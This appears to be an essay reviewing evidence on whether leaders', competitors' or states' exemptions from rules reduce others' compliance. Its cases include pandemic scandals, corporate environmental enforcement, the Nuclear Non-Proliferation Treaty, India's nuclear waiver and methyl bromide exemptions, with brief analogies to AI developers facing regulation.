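In 2020 the Dutch justice minister, Ferd Grapperhaus, was caught on camera breaking the 1.5-metre distancing rule at his own wedding. He was responsible for enforcing the rule and had called people who broke it antisocial. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that he apologised twice and survived a motion of censure supported by nearly the whole opposition. In a poll described in NL Times' *47% want Justice Min. gone after breaking distancing rules at his wedding* (2020), 66% of respondents thought he had lost his credibility on the subject, but only 35% of his own party's supporters agreed.

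No published study seems to have measured whether the Dutch then kept less distance. University of Amsterdam researchers (2020) found that compliance had already fallen sharply between May and July, before the wedding, so simply comparing spring with autumn would be misleading. Later surveys by the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, suggest that people can comply despite distrust. Confidence in the government's approach had dropped to 16% by November 2021, yet nearly everyone followed some of the measures, such as not shaking hands, until they were lifted.

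In one of Argentina's two scandals, the public learned in February 2021 that officials and people close to politicians had been vaccinated before their turn. This resembles a discretionary waiver more than a lockdown party does, because officials let favoured people skip a queue that everyone else had to wait in. In a poll that month, 61% of respondents distrusted the vaccination plan and 71% wanted the officials involved to resign (Buenos Aires Times' *Survey* (2021)). The poll does not show how many distrusted the plan before the scandal.

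In August 2021 a photo appeared of President Alberto Fernández at a birthday party for his partner in the presidential residence at Olivos. Buenos Aires Times' *President Fernández under fire for Olivos birthday party during lockdown* (2021) dated the photo to July 2020, during Argentina's strictest lockdown. In 2022 a court let the couple settle the case with a payment, and the public was outraged, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's society outraged as President "buys his way out of lockdown"* (2022). People may be as angry about a punishment that seems too lenient as they would be about no punishment at all.

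In *Between the personal and the political*, Cordero and Carter (2023) surveyed 701 people in Tucumán province a month after the photo appeared. Respondents repeatedly brought up the party and the early vaccinations when explaining why they distrusted politicians. One man complained that leaders "did everything that the people were forbidden to do". The survey didn't measure whether people who distrusted politicians followed the rules less. But distrust did not prevent mass vaccination. During the wave of infections that began in March 2021, 57% of Argentines received at least one dose.

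Peruvians also learned in February 2021 that a former president, Martín Vizcarra, had secretly received a vaccine months earlier. The story broke during an opinion survey, so Amaya could compare people interviewed before and after it. Those interviewed afterwards thought corruption was more common and trusted national and local government less. But *Panic, denial, and the search for "magic remedies"*, a study of how Peruvians responded to the pandemic, reports that vaccines remained widely accepted. Some people were reluctant at first to take Chinese vaccines, partly because of the scandal and partly because of false stories in the media.

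Officials who jump the queue for a vaccine may harm compliance less than officials who break a lockdown, because getting vaccinated early is evidence that they fear the virus, while holding a party suggests that they do not. People who resent the queue-jumping still have good reason to want the vaccine themselves.

### What people report about themselves

Weinberg's *Longitudinal Study Shows Decline of Trust in Politicians During Covid-19* linked trust to compliance in the same individuals. He surveyed 1,200 people in the UK in April 2020 and more than 700 of them again in December 2021. Trust in politicians had fallen by 13% overall and by 19% among people who had the prime minister in mind, but had hardly changed among those thinking of their local MP. People who had lost the most trust were the least likely to say they always wore a mask where they were supposed to, and unvaccinated people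 had lost nearly twice as much trust as vaccinated people.

Surveying the same people twice is an advantage, but the surveys were 20 months apart. Someone who came to oppose vaccination in that time might have lost trust in politicians because they promoted it. The loss of trust was also closely related to dissatisfaction with how the government had handled the pandemic, so scandals may not have been the main cause.

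In interviews, people connect politicians' conduct to their own more directly. For *Understanding a constellation of eight COVID-19 disease prevention behaviours* (2023), Chater, Brook-Rowland and colleagues interviewed 23 people connected with English schools, care homes and warehouses in the second half of 2021. Annie, who had seen politicians hugging at a barbecue during the G7 summit, asked, "why can't I be doing the same sort of thing?" Thomas said many people had given up after Cummings and Matt Hancock, the health secretary. Jamie, a warehouse worker, objected to a senior manager who told staff to wear masks and then walked around without one.

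But all three also described following at least some of the rules in their interviews. Annie said she would isolate if told to, Thomas had made a habit of testing himself, and Jamie wore a mask at work. Their complaints show that people see a leader's breach as a reason to stop complying, but not that they actually stop.

People may also cite politicians' conduct to explain other people's behaviour rather than their own. In focus groups for *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, participants tended to describe their own lapses as mistakes caused by confusing rules, and other people's as deliberate. Interviews may therefore exaggerate how often a scandal leads to deliberate rule-breaking. Alternatively, participants may have been too embarrassed to admit that they had broken rules deliberately.

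### Supporters, opponents and people already inclined to break the rule

A leader's supporters are the most likely to follow him when he says a rule is unnecessary, as in Brazil, because they are more willing to believe him. But they may feel betrayed when he breaks a rule he claims to believe in. In the Partygate experiment, the reminder reduced trust in every group of UK politicians and officials among people who wanted Scotland to stay in the UK. Among supporters of independence, it significantly reduced trust only in UK civil servants, perhaps because many independence supporters already had little trust in the UK government. Weinberg found that Conservative voters, whose party was in power, lost about as much trust as opposition voters.

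Surprise may affect how people react to a scandal more than party loyalty does. Ajzenman found a larger increase in cheating in Mexican municipalities where people had previously thought the governing party honest. Morena, the national governing party, had campaigned against corruption, and in Oaxaca, footage of its politicians reduced turnout by 22 percentage points, regardless of which party people had supported. People learn little from a scandal if they already thought the politician corrupt. By the same reasoning, a breach by an AI developer with a reputation for caution could do more damage than one by a developer already considered reckless, though these studies did not test companies.

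Opponents' behaviour is harder to predict. Neville and colleagues would expect opponents to become more careful, but Labour supporters became less careful in the Cummings reminder experiment.

That experiment also suggested that a breach gives an excuse to people who already intended to bend the rules. A participant in the British focus groups similarly predicted that news of a vaccine would encourage habitual rule-breakers but leave careful people unchanged. The 16% rise in theft in Italy is an overall figure, so it could reflect either honest shoppers starting to steal or occasional thieves stealing more often.

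## Do companies comply less when competitors escape the rules?

A shopper in Modena who reads about a corrupt mayor can steal something the same evening, but an executive who resents a competitor's rule-breaking can change what her company does only if other people go along with her. Suppose the chief executive of a chemical company is furious that a competitor polluted a river and escaped a fine. Her lawyers will still warn her about the penalties for doing the same, the engineer who runs the treatment plant may have a professional licence to lose, and investors may not want the risk.

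Financial pressure meets less resistance inside a company than a sense of unfairness does. If a competitor charges lower prices because it spends nothing on treatment, managers will discuss the lost orders at the next budget meeting whether or not anyone thinks the situation is unfair. The lost business is the competitive cost, k(1 − s), in the compliance condition. It is the same whether the competitor has a legal exemption, a friend in the ministry or good luck.

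### What companies take from a competitor's punishment

Researchers have mostly studied the opposite case, in which the competitor is punished. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan chose eight cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced a serious penalty in the second half of 2000, then telephoned 233 businesses in the same industries and regions. In one case, an executive at a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence for letting metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years.

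Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, even though they were responsible for environmental compliance. But 89% remembered at least one fine against another company, and 63% said that news of such a fine had at some point led them to act. Most of those who acted had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third of all respondents had installed new equipment.

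According to the standard theory of deterrence, a company that hears of a competitor's fine complies more because it becomes more afraid of getting caught. The survey gave this little support. Respondents who thought a violator was likely to be caught and fined were no more likely to have acted than those who thought it would probably get away with it. Respondents had also paid little attention to the size of the penalties. Of those willing to guess the fine in their industry's case, about two-thirds guessed too low by roughly a factor of ten.

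Thornton and colleagues concluded that most of these companies already meant to comply, and that the news instead reminded them to check that their own routines were working and reassured them that they were not foolish to spend money on compliance while others cheated. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, had made a point similar to the second one. He estimated that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the 5% were caught and punished. These figures were an administrator's impressions, and he may have overestimated the last group, which was much smaller in the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues.

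The evidence for reassurance is indirect, because the survey had no question about whether a competitor's penalty had reassured anyone. But when respondents learned the real penalty in their industry's case, 85% thought it reasonable, and most of the others thought it too lenient. Respondents also spoke of the violators with some contempt, as people do about someone who has cheated them. That contempt is harder to explain if they were mainly afraid of the same punishment.

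If punishing a cheat reassures the companies that comply, letting a favoured company off should worry them. How much it worries them probably depends on how often they have seen others punished. The typical respondent to Thornton and colleagues' survey could recall about eight fines from the previous year or two, so one company that escaped would have been an exception to a familiar pattern. Companies under a new regulator that has never fined anyone have seen no such pattern. American environmental enforcement was more than 25 years old at the time of the survey, and Thornton and colleagues thought news of penalties might well matter more in the early years of a regulatory programme.

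In the Denver case, the city's other electroplaters competed for ten years with a company that ignored warnings and saved the cost of treating its waste. This could have been a direct test of the effect of leniency, but the survey covered how companies responded to penalties. It cannot show whether any competitors cut back on treatment during that time, or whether they even knew what the company was doing.

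### Small firms watch their competitors more closely

Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, addressed the question more directly through longer interviews with 34 companies in Washington and Ohio. These were electroplaters, most of them tiny, and chemical companies, some of them very large. Electroplaters who complained about enforcement usually did so because another company had been treated more leniently. One had paid $10,000 for testing new equipment late, while another company that dumped its waste had paid $1,000.

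The researchers asked what would happen if the rules stayed but enforcement stopped. Most electroplaters expected some companies in the industry to stop complying, but said their own would keep complying. They would keep running the treatment systems they already had, though they might let small duties such as labelling hazardous materials slip, and might not buy expensive new equipment. One respondent said that before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000, "you'd look at what some of the other people are doing".

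So when a competitor escapes the rules, a company seems more likely to hold back new investment in compliance than to undo what it has already done. These answers probably understate the effect, since people find it easier to predict bad behaviour in others than in themselves.

Only one of the eight large chemical companies said, when asked directly, that hearing about penalties on others motivated it, compared with six of the nine small and medium-sized ones. The large companies treated the law as a minimum and usually went well beyond it, because a scandal could drive away customers or lead neighbours to oppose their next building permit. They needed the goodwill of both groups however their competitors behaved, and none suggested that its own commitment depended on anyone else's.

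This seems to conflict with the telephone survey, in which larger companies were more likely to have acted on news of a penalty. But "large" in that survey meant at least 100 employees, while in the chemical interviews it meant more than 1,000. A company with 200 employees may have someone who can review its procedures and still be small enough for a fine to hurt.

The interviews also contain some evidence against the idea that unequal enforcement spreads non-compliance. Large firms thought that small ones were getting away with violations, and small firms thought the same of large ones, yet most firms said that they complied. It helped that they did not expect to get away with violations themselves. Inspectors visited every electroplater at least once a year, and many owners thought that a serious violation would eventually put them out of business. Companies may tolerate others escaping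 the rules for a long time if they are sure that they cannot do the same.

Both studies relied on what companies said about themselves, and roughly half or more of the companies approached for interviews did not take part. However, official records showed that the electroplaters who took part had been out of compliance about as often as those who did not.

### Does fair treatment make companies comply?

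Electroplaters who resented a competitor's smaller fine were complaining about procedural justice. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of whether perceptions of procedural justice affect an organisation's compliance. In 1987 the Australian government had taken over the inspection of nursing homes and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. Inspectors rated each home twice, usually about 18 months apart. After the second inspection, the directors of nursing, who ran the homes, answered questions about how fair the inspectors had been.

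Homes whose directors thought the process was fairer had not improved by a statistically significant amount more than others. Each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale went with only 0.15 more standards met. The researchers also tested each aspect of fairness separately, including whether inspectors treated different businesses consistently, which is part of the neutrality that an exemption violates. Perceived consistency did not predict improvement either, although only about half of the directors agreed that the inspectors were consistent.

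The only aspect that predicted improvement was control, the directors' sense that inspectors listened to them and that they could influence the result. A regulator can give a company that sense of control while exempting its competitor. Even this finding is somewhat uncertain, because directors gave their opinions after the second inspection, and a good rating may have persuaded some of them that the inspectors had listened.

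Fairness was much more closely related to directors' satisfaction with the regulator, with a correlation of 0.54. The homes' actual ratings were almost unrelated to that satisfaction. Research on citizens and the police shows the same pattern.

This null result deserves weight because it rests on inspectors' ratings of real organisations instead of promises. But the directors were complaining that inspectors differed from one another, and few suspected bias. In fact, two inspectors who rated the same home independently nearly always agreed. Makkai and Braithwaite warn that other aspects of fairness might matter more where companies are less content with the regulator. Ordinary complaints about inconsistency did not reduce compliance in this study, but none of the directors had watched a competitor with friends in government escape the standards altogether.

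A company that resents its regulator can also retaliate in ways that are hard to see. The head of an American nursing home association told the researchers that if a facility thinks a fine is unfair, it will take the money out of food or medical supplies and blame the bureaucrats. He had an interest in making fines sound harmful. Still, a company could easily meet every requirement an inspector checks and save money on the rest.

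Other work on the same nursing homes suggests that managers care most about how the regulator deals with them. Braithwaite and Makkai found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers felt they had been treated as trustworthy. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, which used interviews with 410 chief executives, found partial support for the idea that executives comply more when they expect inspectors to detect a breach. Expecting certain or severe punishment made no difference. If that is generally true, a regulator that publicly exposes a favoured company's breach but fails to punish it may lose less deterrence than one that never inspects the company. It would still do little to reassure the company's competitors.

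Companies may also judge the regulator and the law separately. Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, criticise earlier research for asking whether people thought the authority was legitimate but not what they thought of the laws it enforced. The distinction matters for exemptions because regulators seldom write them. If the legislature exempted a competitor from a statute, a chemical company could lose respect for that statute while still respecting its local inspector, and the inspector's fairness would do little to restore the company's respect for the law.

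### Companies with friends in government

Political connections often work as an unwritten exemption. Tulane University's *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA* reports that, over nearly 40 years, companies that gave to politicians' campaigns faced fewer EPA enforcement actions and smaller fines than similar companies without connections. The University of Waterloo's *Politically connected firms face softer penalties for bribery* reports a similar advantage in 151 cases of American companies caught bribing foreign officials between 1995 and 2020.

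Companies that donate to candidates may differ from those that don't, so Wiedemann (2022) compared companies that had backed the winner of a close election for state attorney general with companies that had backed the loser. Backing the winner reduced a company's chance of being investigated by 3 to 6 percentage points, although the result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Among companies that were convicted or settled, those that had backed the winner also paid much less.

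These studies show that some companies get easier treatment. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) examined whether this privilege harms safety, using workplace deaths from 2008 to 2013 at companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges, in industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. Fisman and Wang counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, vice-mayor or more senior official.

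| Measure | Connected companies | Unconnected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year without deaths* | 0% | 4.6% |
| Chance of a pollution fine in a year* | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Fall in death rate after provinces tied officials' promotion to safety | 86% | 30% |

*Only companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period.

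The same company also had a higher death rate in years when it employed a connected executive than in years when it did not. This makes it less likely that connected companies simply had more dangerous work, though Fisman and Wang caution that companies do not acquire connections at random. Connected companies also had a return on assets about one percentage point higher, and lower spending on safety could explain a good part of that difference.

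An unconnected competitor therefore had both a grievance and a commercial reason to neglect safety. Fisman and Wang did not test whether any did so, but the last row of the table provides some indirect evidence. From 2005, Chinese provinces began to refuse promotion to officials who missed their safety targets, so officials who were lenient with a well-connected company put their own promotion at risk. If unconnected companies had been neglecting safety because their connected competitors could, they should have become more careful once that privilege shrank. Their death rate fell by 30%, but deaths were falling throughout the country, and after adjusting for that, the researchers found that the policy had almost no effect on unconnected companies.

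This is modest evidence against contagion. Deaths at unconnected companies were already rare, so a small change in how carefully they worked might not have shown up. It is also unclear whether the competitive pressure on unconnected companies eased, because connected companies' profits did not clearly fall. Connected companies received fewer pollution fines after the reform, and the researchers suspect that these companies had begun to use their influence to save on pollution control instead of safety.

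Direct evidence that misconduct spreads between companies is hard to interpret. In the United States, financial misconduct tends to rise at the same time among companies in the same city, even when they are in unrelated industries. These companies don't compete with each other, so losing business to rule-breakers cannot explain the pattern. Executives who mix socially may pick up each other's standards, but a lapse in local enforcement would produce the same pattern.

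Punishment provides a cleaner test than misconduct, because researchers know when it happened and who received it. *Punish One, Teach A Hundred* (D'Acunto and Xie, 2022) examines Chinese state-owned companies punished for fraudulent loan guarantees (promises to repay someone else's debt). Afterwards, other state-owned companies in the same place or industry cut their own guarantees. Their cuts were larger than those of neighbouring companies not owned by the state and of state-owned companies elsewhere, although all of them had access to the same news.

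The companies that reacted most were those most similar to the one punished. They may have assumed until then that state ownership would protect them. Leniency could also affect some companies more than others, encouraging other insiders to break the rules because they expect the same treatment, while outsiders stay cautious. An unconnected company that sees a minister's friend escape a fine has no more reason to expect leniency itself. But this is an inference from how companies responded to punishment, and they may respond differently to leniency.

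A company can also respond to a competitor's privilege by reporting the competitor's breach to the regulator, or it can try to get a privilege of its own by hiring a former politician or lobbying for a wider exemption. In either case, its own compliance may not change. But a wider exemption would reduce what the law requires, so safety could get worse without any additional violations.

### When the rule-breaker is the boss

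Staff see their managers' breaches more closely than competitors do, and their managers also control their pay. Thornton and colleagues cite a survey of American environmental lawyers in which 74% agreed that non-compliance demoralises a company's staff. But this is only the lawyers' opinion, and demoralised employees may keep doing their jobs properly, resign or call the regulator.

The interviews with electroplaters show that managers can strongly influence compliance. At one Ohio company, a new manager from a firm that had always complied fully found that environmental work had been neglected and had the company appoint a full-time coordinator. The owner of another company told his workers that a fine would cost them their pay rise. Staff in both cases had reason to follow a manager who wanted them to comply, and they would have much the same reason to follow one who wanted to save money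 on compliance. An experiment by d'Adda and colleagues suggests that many would do so, since false reports were more common in laboratory firms with dishonest leaders.

Professional duty discourages companies from complying less when competitors escape the rules, because the people in charge of compliance are often engineers, nurses or safety specialists with their own standards. Some of the environmental managers that Gunningham and colleagues interviewed were also more afraid of losing their jobs than of legal penalties. That fear keeps managers careful when their employer wants to comply, but if the employer wants to break the rule, they may lose their jobs for refusing.

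Death rates at the Chinese companies rose when a connected executive arrived, which also shows that a change at the top can quickly make a workplace more dangerous. The most likely reason is that the company spent less on safety or faced fewer inspections. Workers may have become careless because they saw that managers were careless, but nobody measured this. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare workers who knew about a manager's breach with workers who did not, under the same budget and inspectors.

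### From hundreds of companies to a handful

About 70% of the businesses in the telephone survey had fewer than 100 employees, and most had never noticed the leading enforcement case in their own industry. That lack of awareness kept news of penalties from having much effect on American factories. It is hardly a problem among the few companies that build the most capable AI models, which will notice if a regulator punishes one of them or lets it off. A single decision could therefore have more influence on them, making them either more or less likely to comply.

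The leading AI companies resemble the large chemical companies in size and visibility, which is mildly encouraging, because those chemical companies did not make their compliance depend on competitors. Pulp mills are another useful comparison. Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied 14 mills in four countries, all closely watched by regulators, neighbours or environmental groups. All generally complied with their permits, and most polluted less than they were allowed to. Over the years, regulation had narrowed the gap between the best and worst mills. The remaining differences came mainly from local community pressure and managers' attitudes. Economic pressure limited how far any mill would go beyond the law.

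That pressure works because neighbours can smell a pulp mill and regulators can measure what it puts in the water. A small electroplater in Washington thought inspectors would easily trace a spill to him because nobody else in the county used the same chemicals. Careless testing of an AI model leaves no such trace. Concern for its reputation will therefore do more to make a developer take steps that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety framework, than to make it test thoroughly.

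Chemical companies also had a reason to want their competitors to operate safely. After the leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry, and chemical companies felt like "hostages of each other", a phrase the political scientist Joseph Rees had used for nuclear power companies after the Three Mile Island accident. AI developers could be in the same position. A developer that sees a rival escape the safety rules might take more care, or press the regulator to act, because an accident at the rival would hurt both companies. But the chemical industry learned this from a disaster, and a company that has not lived through one may think more about the customers it is losing to a rival.

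Cost is probably the most important difference. For a large chemical company, pollution control was a manageable expense, and some of it saved money on materials and waste disposal. Gunningham and colleagues could not say whether such companies would take the law as seriously if they were short of cash or thinking only of the near future. An AI developer that believes a two-month delay could lose it the lead is thinking about the near future, however much money it has. The electroplaters' answers suggest that it would probably keep the tests it already runs, but look at what its rivals were doing before paying for the next, more expensive one.

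## Do governments comply less when other governments are exempt?

A company that resents a competitor's exemption still has to obey the law, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. A government that thinks a treaty is unfair can therefore stay out, withdraw, or remain a member and vote against stricter rules, all without breaking the treaty.

### Five states that may keep the bomb

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. The treaty requires every member except these five to promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

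The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains an insider exemption, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while barring other members from acquiring them. *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* recounts that Washington and Moscow drafted the rules together in the mid-1960s while building up their own arsenals. Each of the five can also veto the removal of its exemption, since amending the treaty requires all their votes. In return, Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Many governments without nuclear weapons think the five have not kept that promise, so they see them as breaking the rules as well as being exempt from some of them.

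The linkage hypothesis is the idea that the nuclear states' failure to disarm weakens other states' compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf noticed that commentators on both sides treated their answer as self-evident, so in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) he tried to collect every argument for and against the hypothesis. His Belfer Center policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes a direct link, in which the nuclear states' conduct prompts another state to seek the bomb, from an indirect one, in which their conduct makes other states less willing to enforce the treaty. Weaker enforcement leaves fewer obstacles for a state that wants the bomb for its own reasons.

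Sceptics usually reply that states seek nuclear weapons because they fear their neighbours, and that American or Russian disarmament would not change this. Some predict the opposite of linkage, arguing that if the United States cut its arsenal, allies that rely on its protection might build their own weapons. Knopf thinks this danger is manageable, because his research on security guarantees found that allies look mainly at their relationship with Washington and seldom at the number of American warheads.

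Knopf answers the first objection by noting that the feared neighbour may itself be one of the five. Indian elites, for example, often cite China's bomb as a reason India needed one. He concludes that some linkage probably exists and that its strength varies from case to case. But the Indian example has little to do with fairness, because China's weapons would have frightened India even if no treaty had permitted them.

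Knopf considers resentment the strongest reason to expect a link. The nuclear states keep asking the others to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, while they have not fulfilled their own side of the bargain. People often react emotionally to unequal treatment, so some governments might refuse to help strengthen the treaty even though a stronger treaty would make them safer. He still expects progress on disarmament to have only a modest effect.

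The main statistical test, *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016), found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to states without the bomb, or how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. A former US official argues more simply in New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* that proliferation problems got worse over two decades even though the superpowers' arsenals shrank dramatically.

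This is good evidence that cutting warheads does not increase compliance. It is weaker evidence about the exemption, which has stayed the same since the treaty took effect in 1970, regardless of how many warheads the United States had. Knopf had also argued that other governments care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the five exempt governments mean to keep their weapons forever, so the US Senate's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty would matter more to them than another round of cuts.

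Supporters of linkage rely mostly on history. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) asks whether Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would have joined the treaty without nuclear weapons if the United States and Russia had not been deeply cutting their own arsenals. It also credits those cuts with creating norms that drew in Argentina and Brazil, while acknowledging that both ended their programmes largely for domestic reasons. But these decisions came around the end of the Cold War, when much else was changing, and Ukraine's owed a good deal to pressure and promises from the great powers.

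According to Scheinman (2021), some governments see the slow pace of disarmament as bad faith, while others attribute it to relations between the major powers. A government in the second group may not feel cheated by the exemption, so it has less reason to retaliate.

### A waiver for India

India never joined the treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium produced with Canadian and American materials and equipment that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. The United States responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. From 1992 the group's guidelines, which are not legally binding, ruled out most nuclear sales to countries like India that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

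President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, and in 2005 his administration agreed to lift the restrictions. It then had to persuade the other suppliers. Squassoni's *The U.S.-Indian Deal and Its Impact* cites participants who described unprecedented pressure, including phone calls from US cabinet members to their foreign counterparts during the negotiations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September 2008 (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008).

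The IAEA's *INFCIRC/734* sets out the terms of a discretionary waiver for one country, India. Suppliers may sell India nuclear goods for inspected civil facilities. India committed to separating those facilities from its military ones, continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests, and not passing technologies that can produce bomb material to states that lack them. It kept its weapons and its uninspected military plants.

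In August 2008, more than 150 experts and organisations from 24 countries wrote to the suppliers' foreign ministers criticising the deal. The Arms Control Association's *Experts and Organizations from 24 Countries Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) summarises their warnings that the deal would divide countries into "good" and "bad" proliferators, and that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Abolition 2000 US-India Working Group* predicted that Pakistan, Israel and North Korea might claim the same treatment. The Global Security Institute's *An open letter to the Foreign Ministers of the Nuclear Supplier Group* said that countries inside the treaty would have to question its value to them.

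Pakistan and Israel made such claims before the suppliers voted. In March 2006 the foreign ministry in Islamabad said Pakistan had "the same claim and expectation" as India. A year later Israel proposed criteria that would have exempted India and itself. NTI, a research organisation that works on nuclear threats, thinks Pakistan's demands were probably a response to the deal, because they began only after its announcement.

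Two of the suppliers went further and disregarded the guidelines. Just before Bush's visit to India in 2006, Russia said it would supply fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, although the group had not yet considered an exemption. China later planned to build two more reactors in Pakistan. Squassoni wrote in 2010 that building them would be a blatant violation.

The deal does not fully explain either decision. Russia had offered India fuel before, and the United States had objected. China had long supplied Pakistan. Washington found it harder to object once it had sought an exception for its own partner. The exception may have served mainly as an excuse, as Cummings's trip may have for people already inclined to bend the lockdown rules. Russia and China were also insiders, as recognised nuclear states with seats in the suppliers' group.

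Competition spread the exemption further. The United States had created the opening for foreign companies to sell to India. Once the suppliers had given their approval, the Bush administration told Congress that it made no sense to hold American companies back when foreign ones could now sell there.

Pakistani officials argued that India could now make more bombs because of its exemption, so Pakistan would need more nuclear material of its own. Squassoni thinks the deal sped up Pakistan's uninspected production of plutonium and uranium. This did not break the treaty, which Pakistan had never joined. Pakistan would have had the same military reason to build up even if it had thought the waiver fair, so its build-up is poor evidence that unfairness reduces compliance.

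Squassoni judged that India's own behaviour had neither improved nor worsened by 2010, and she named no treaty member that left the treaty or began a weapons programme because of the waiver. Ten years after the deal, *India-US Nuclear Deal*, from the New Delhi research institute IDSA, concluded that "the jury is still out" on whether the critics' fears had come true.

The waiver also made some governments resist giving India another privilege. In 2016 India applied to join the suppliers' group itself. China and 11 other countries shifted the discussion to general criteria for admitting nuclear-armed states outside the treaty, and the meeting ended without considering India's bid. Akram (2016), in *The NSG after Seoul*, calls this approach fair and equitable. He is a former Pakistani ambassador, and general criteria would also have helped Pakistan.

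### Methyl bromide after the deadline

Farmers use methyl bromide to kill soil pests before planting. The gas also damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required industrialised countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, as the campaign group Beyond Pesticides explains. US law originally set a 2001 deadline, but Congress postponed it to 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

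A country could continue some uses after its deadline if it obtained a critical-use exemption. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVI/2*, a committee of experts reviews each request and the member governments then decide. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) gives the amounts that governments permitted for 2006 at their meeting in Prague:

| Party | Permitted production and consumption, 2006 (tonnes) |
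|---|---|
| United States | 6,898 |
| European Community | 3,225 |
| Israel | 880 |
| Japan | 581 |
| Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland together | 158 |

The American share was 59%. Pesticide Action Network, another campaign group, says the United States had cut its use to 30% of the 1991 level by 2002, a year ahead of schedule, before the Bush administration began pressing for exemptions. Beyond Pesticides called the exemptions a loophole.

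American companies also held a large stock of methyl bromide from before the ban, 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004. That was nearly twice what the United States was allowed to produce and import for 2006. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Methyl Bromide* shows that the stock fell to 7,941 tonnes in 2006, 4,271 in 2008, 1,803 in 2010, 627 in 2012 and 158 in 2014. The EPA (2015) still authorised exempt production and imports for 2016, more than a decade after the deadline.

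Developing countries therefore saw the richest member use, for ten years, a chemical that they would soon have to give up. Some also had a commercial grievance. Mexican tomato growers, for example, compete with growers in Florida. If the exemptions had badly weakened the rule, we would expect developing countries to have ignored their own deadline or demanded exemptions as large as the American ones.

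Some governments did ask for exemptions. TEAP (2016), a report by the protocol's expert panel, reviewed requests for 2017 and noted that China intended 2018 to be the last year for which it applied. One of the requests, to fumigate mills and dwellings, was for only 83 tonnes, about 1% of the American allowance for 2006, and the panel recommended cutting it to 59 tonnes. This suggests that the phase-out was far advanced, but the evidence is indirect, because a government that intended to cheat would not have applied. A firm answer would require data on each country's actual consumption.

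Developing countries seem to have taken the paperwork less seriously. An exempt country was supposed to have a national plan for ending its critical uses, but the panel reported that only one developing country had supplied one.

The American exemptions may have done little damage because other countries could apply for exemptions under the same criteria, whereas no country can qualify as a nuclear-weapon state by applying. Under the Montreal Protocol, richer countries pay into a fund that helps developing ones switch to alternatives, and those payments may also have outweighed any resentment. And replacing a pesticide is much easier than giving up a weapon that a government thinks it needs to survive.

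### Accusing the accuser

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry accused them of double standards. It said the US government had forced down the Bolivian president's plane in 2013 while looking for Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. Answering criticism with a countercharge like this is called whataboutism.

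Researchers tested its effect in a survey experiment with 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Participants read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it held refugees in squalid, violent detention centres and planned to deport them. The US government criticised the country and promised to punish it. The researchers randomly varied the country (Russia, Turkey or Germany) and its reply.

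Some participants read that the country had no comment or denied the charge. Others read that it had accused the United States of a misdeed and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the accusation. The table compares each countercharge with "no comment".

| American misdeed in the countercharge | Approval of US conduct | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 points | −10 points |
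| Similar but decades old | −13 points | −9 points |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 points | No significant change |

These are large effects for a few sentences of text. Approval fell by about as much when the accuser was Russia (21 points) as when it was Germany (22 points), so the tactic can work even for a government that Americans dislike. The results for Turkey were less consistent.

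Participants also answered questions about why they approved or disapproved. Doubts about whether the American criticism was sincere accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval, and doubts about whether the United States was the right country to police others accounted for about an eighth. These shares are less certain than the main result because the researchers varied the countercharge but did not vary these doubts separately.

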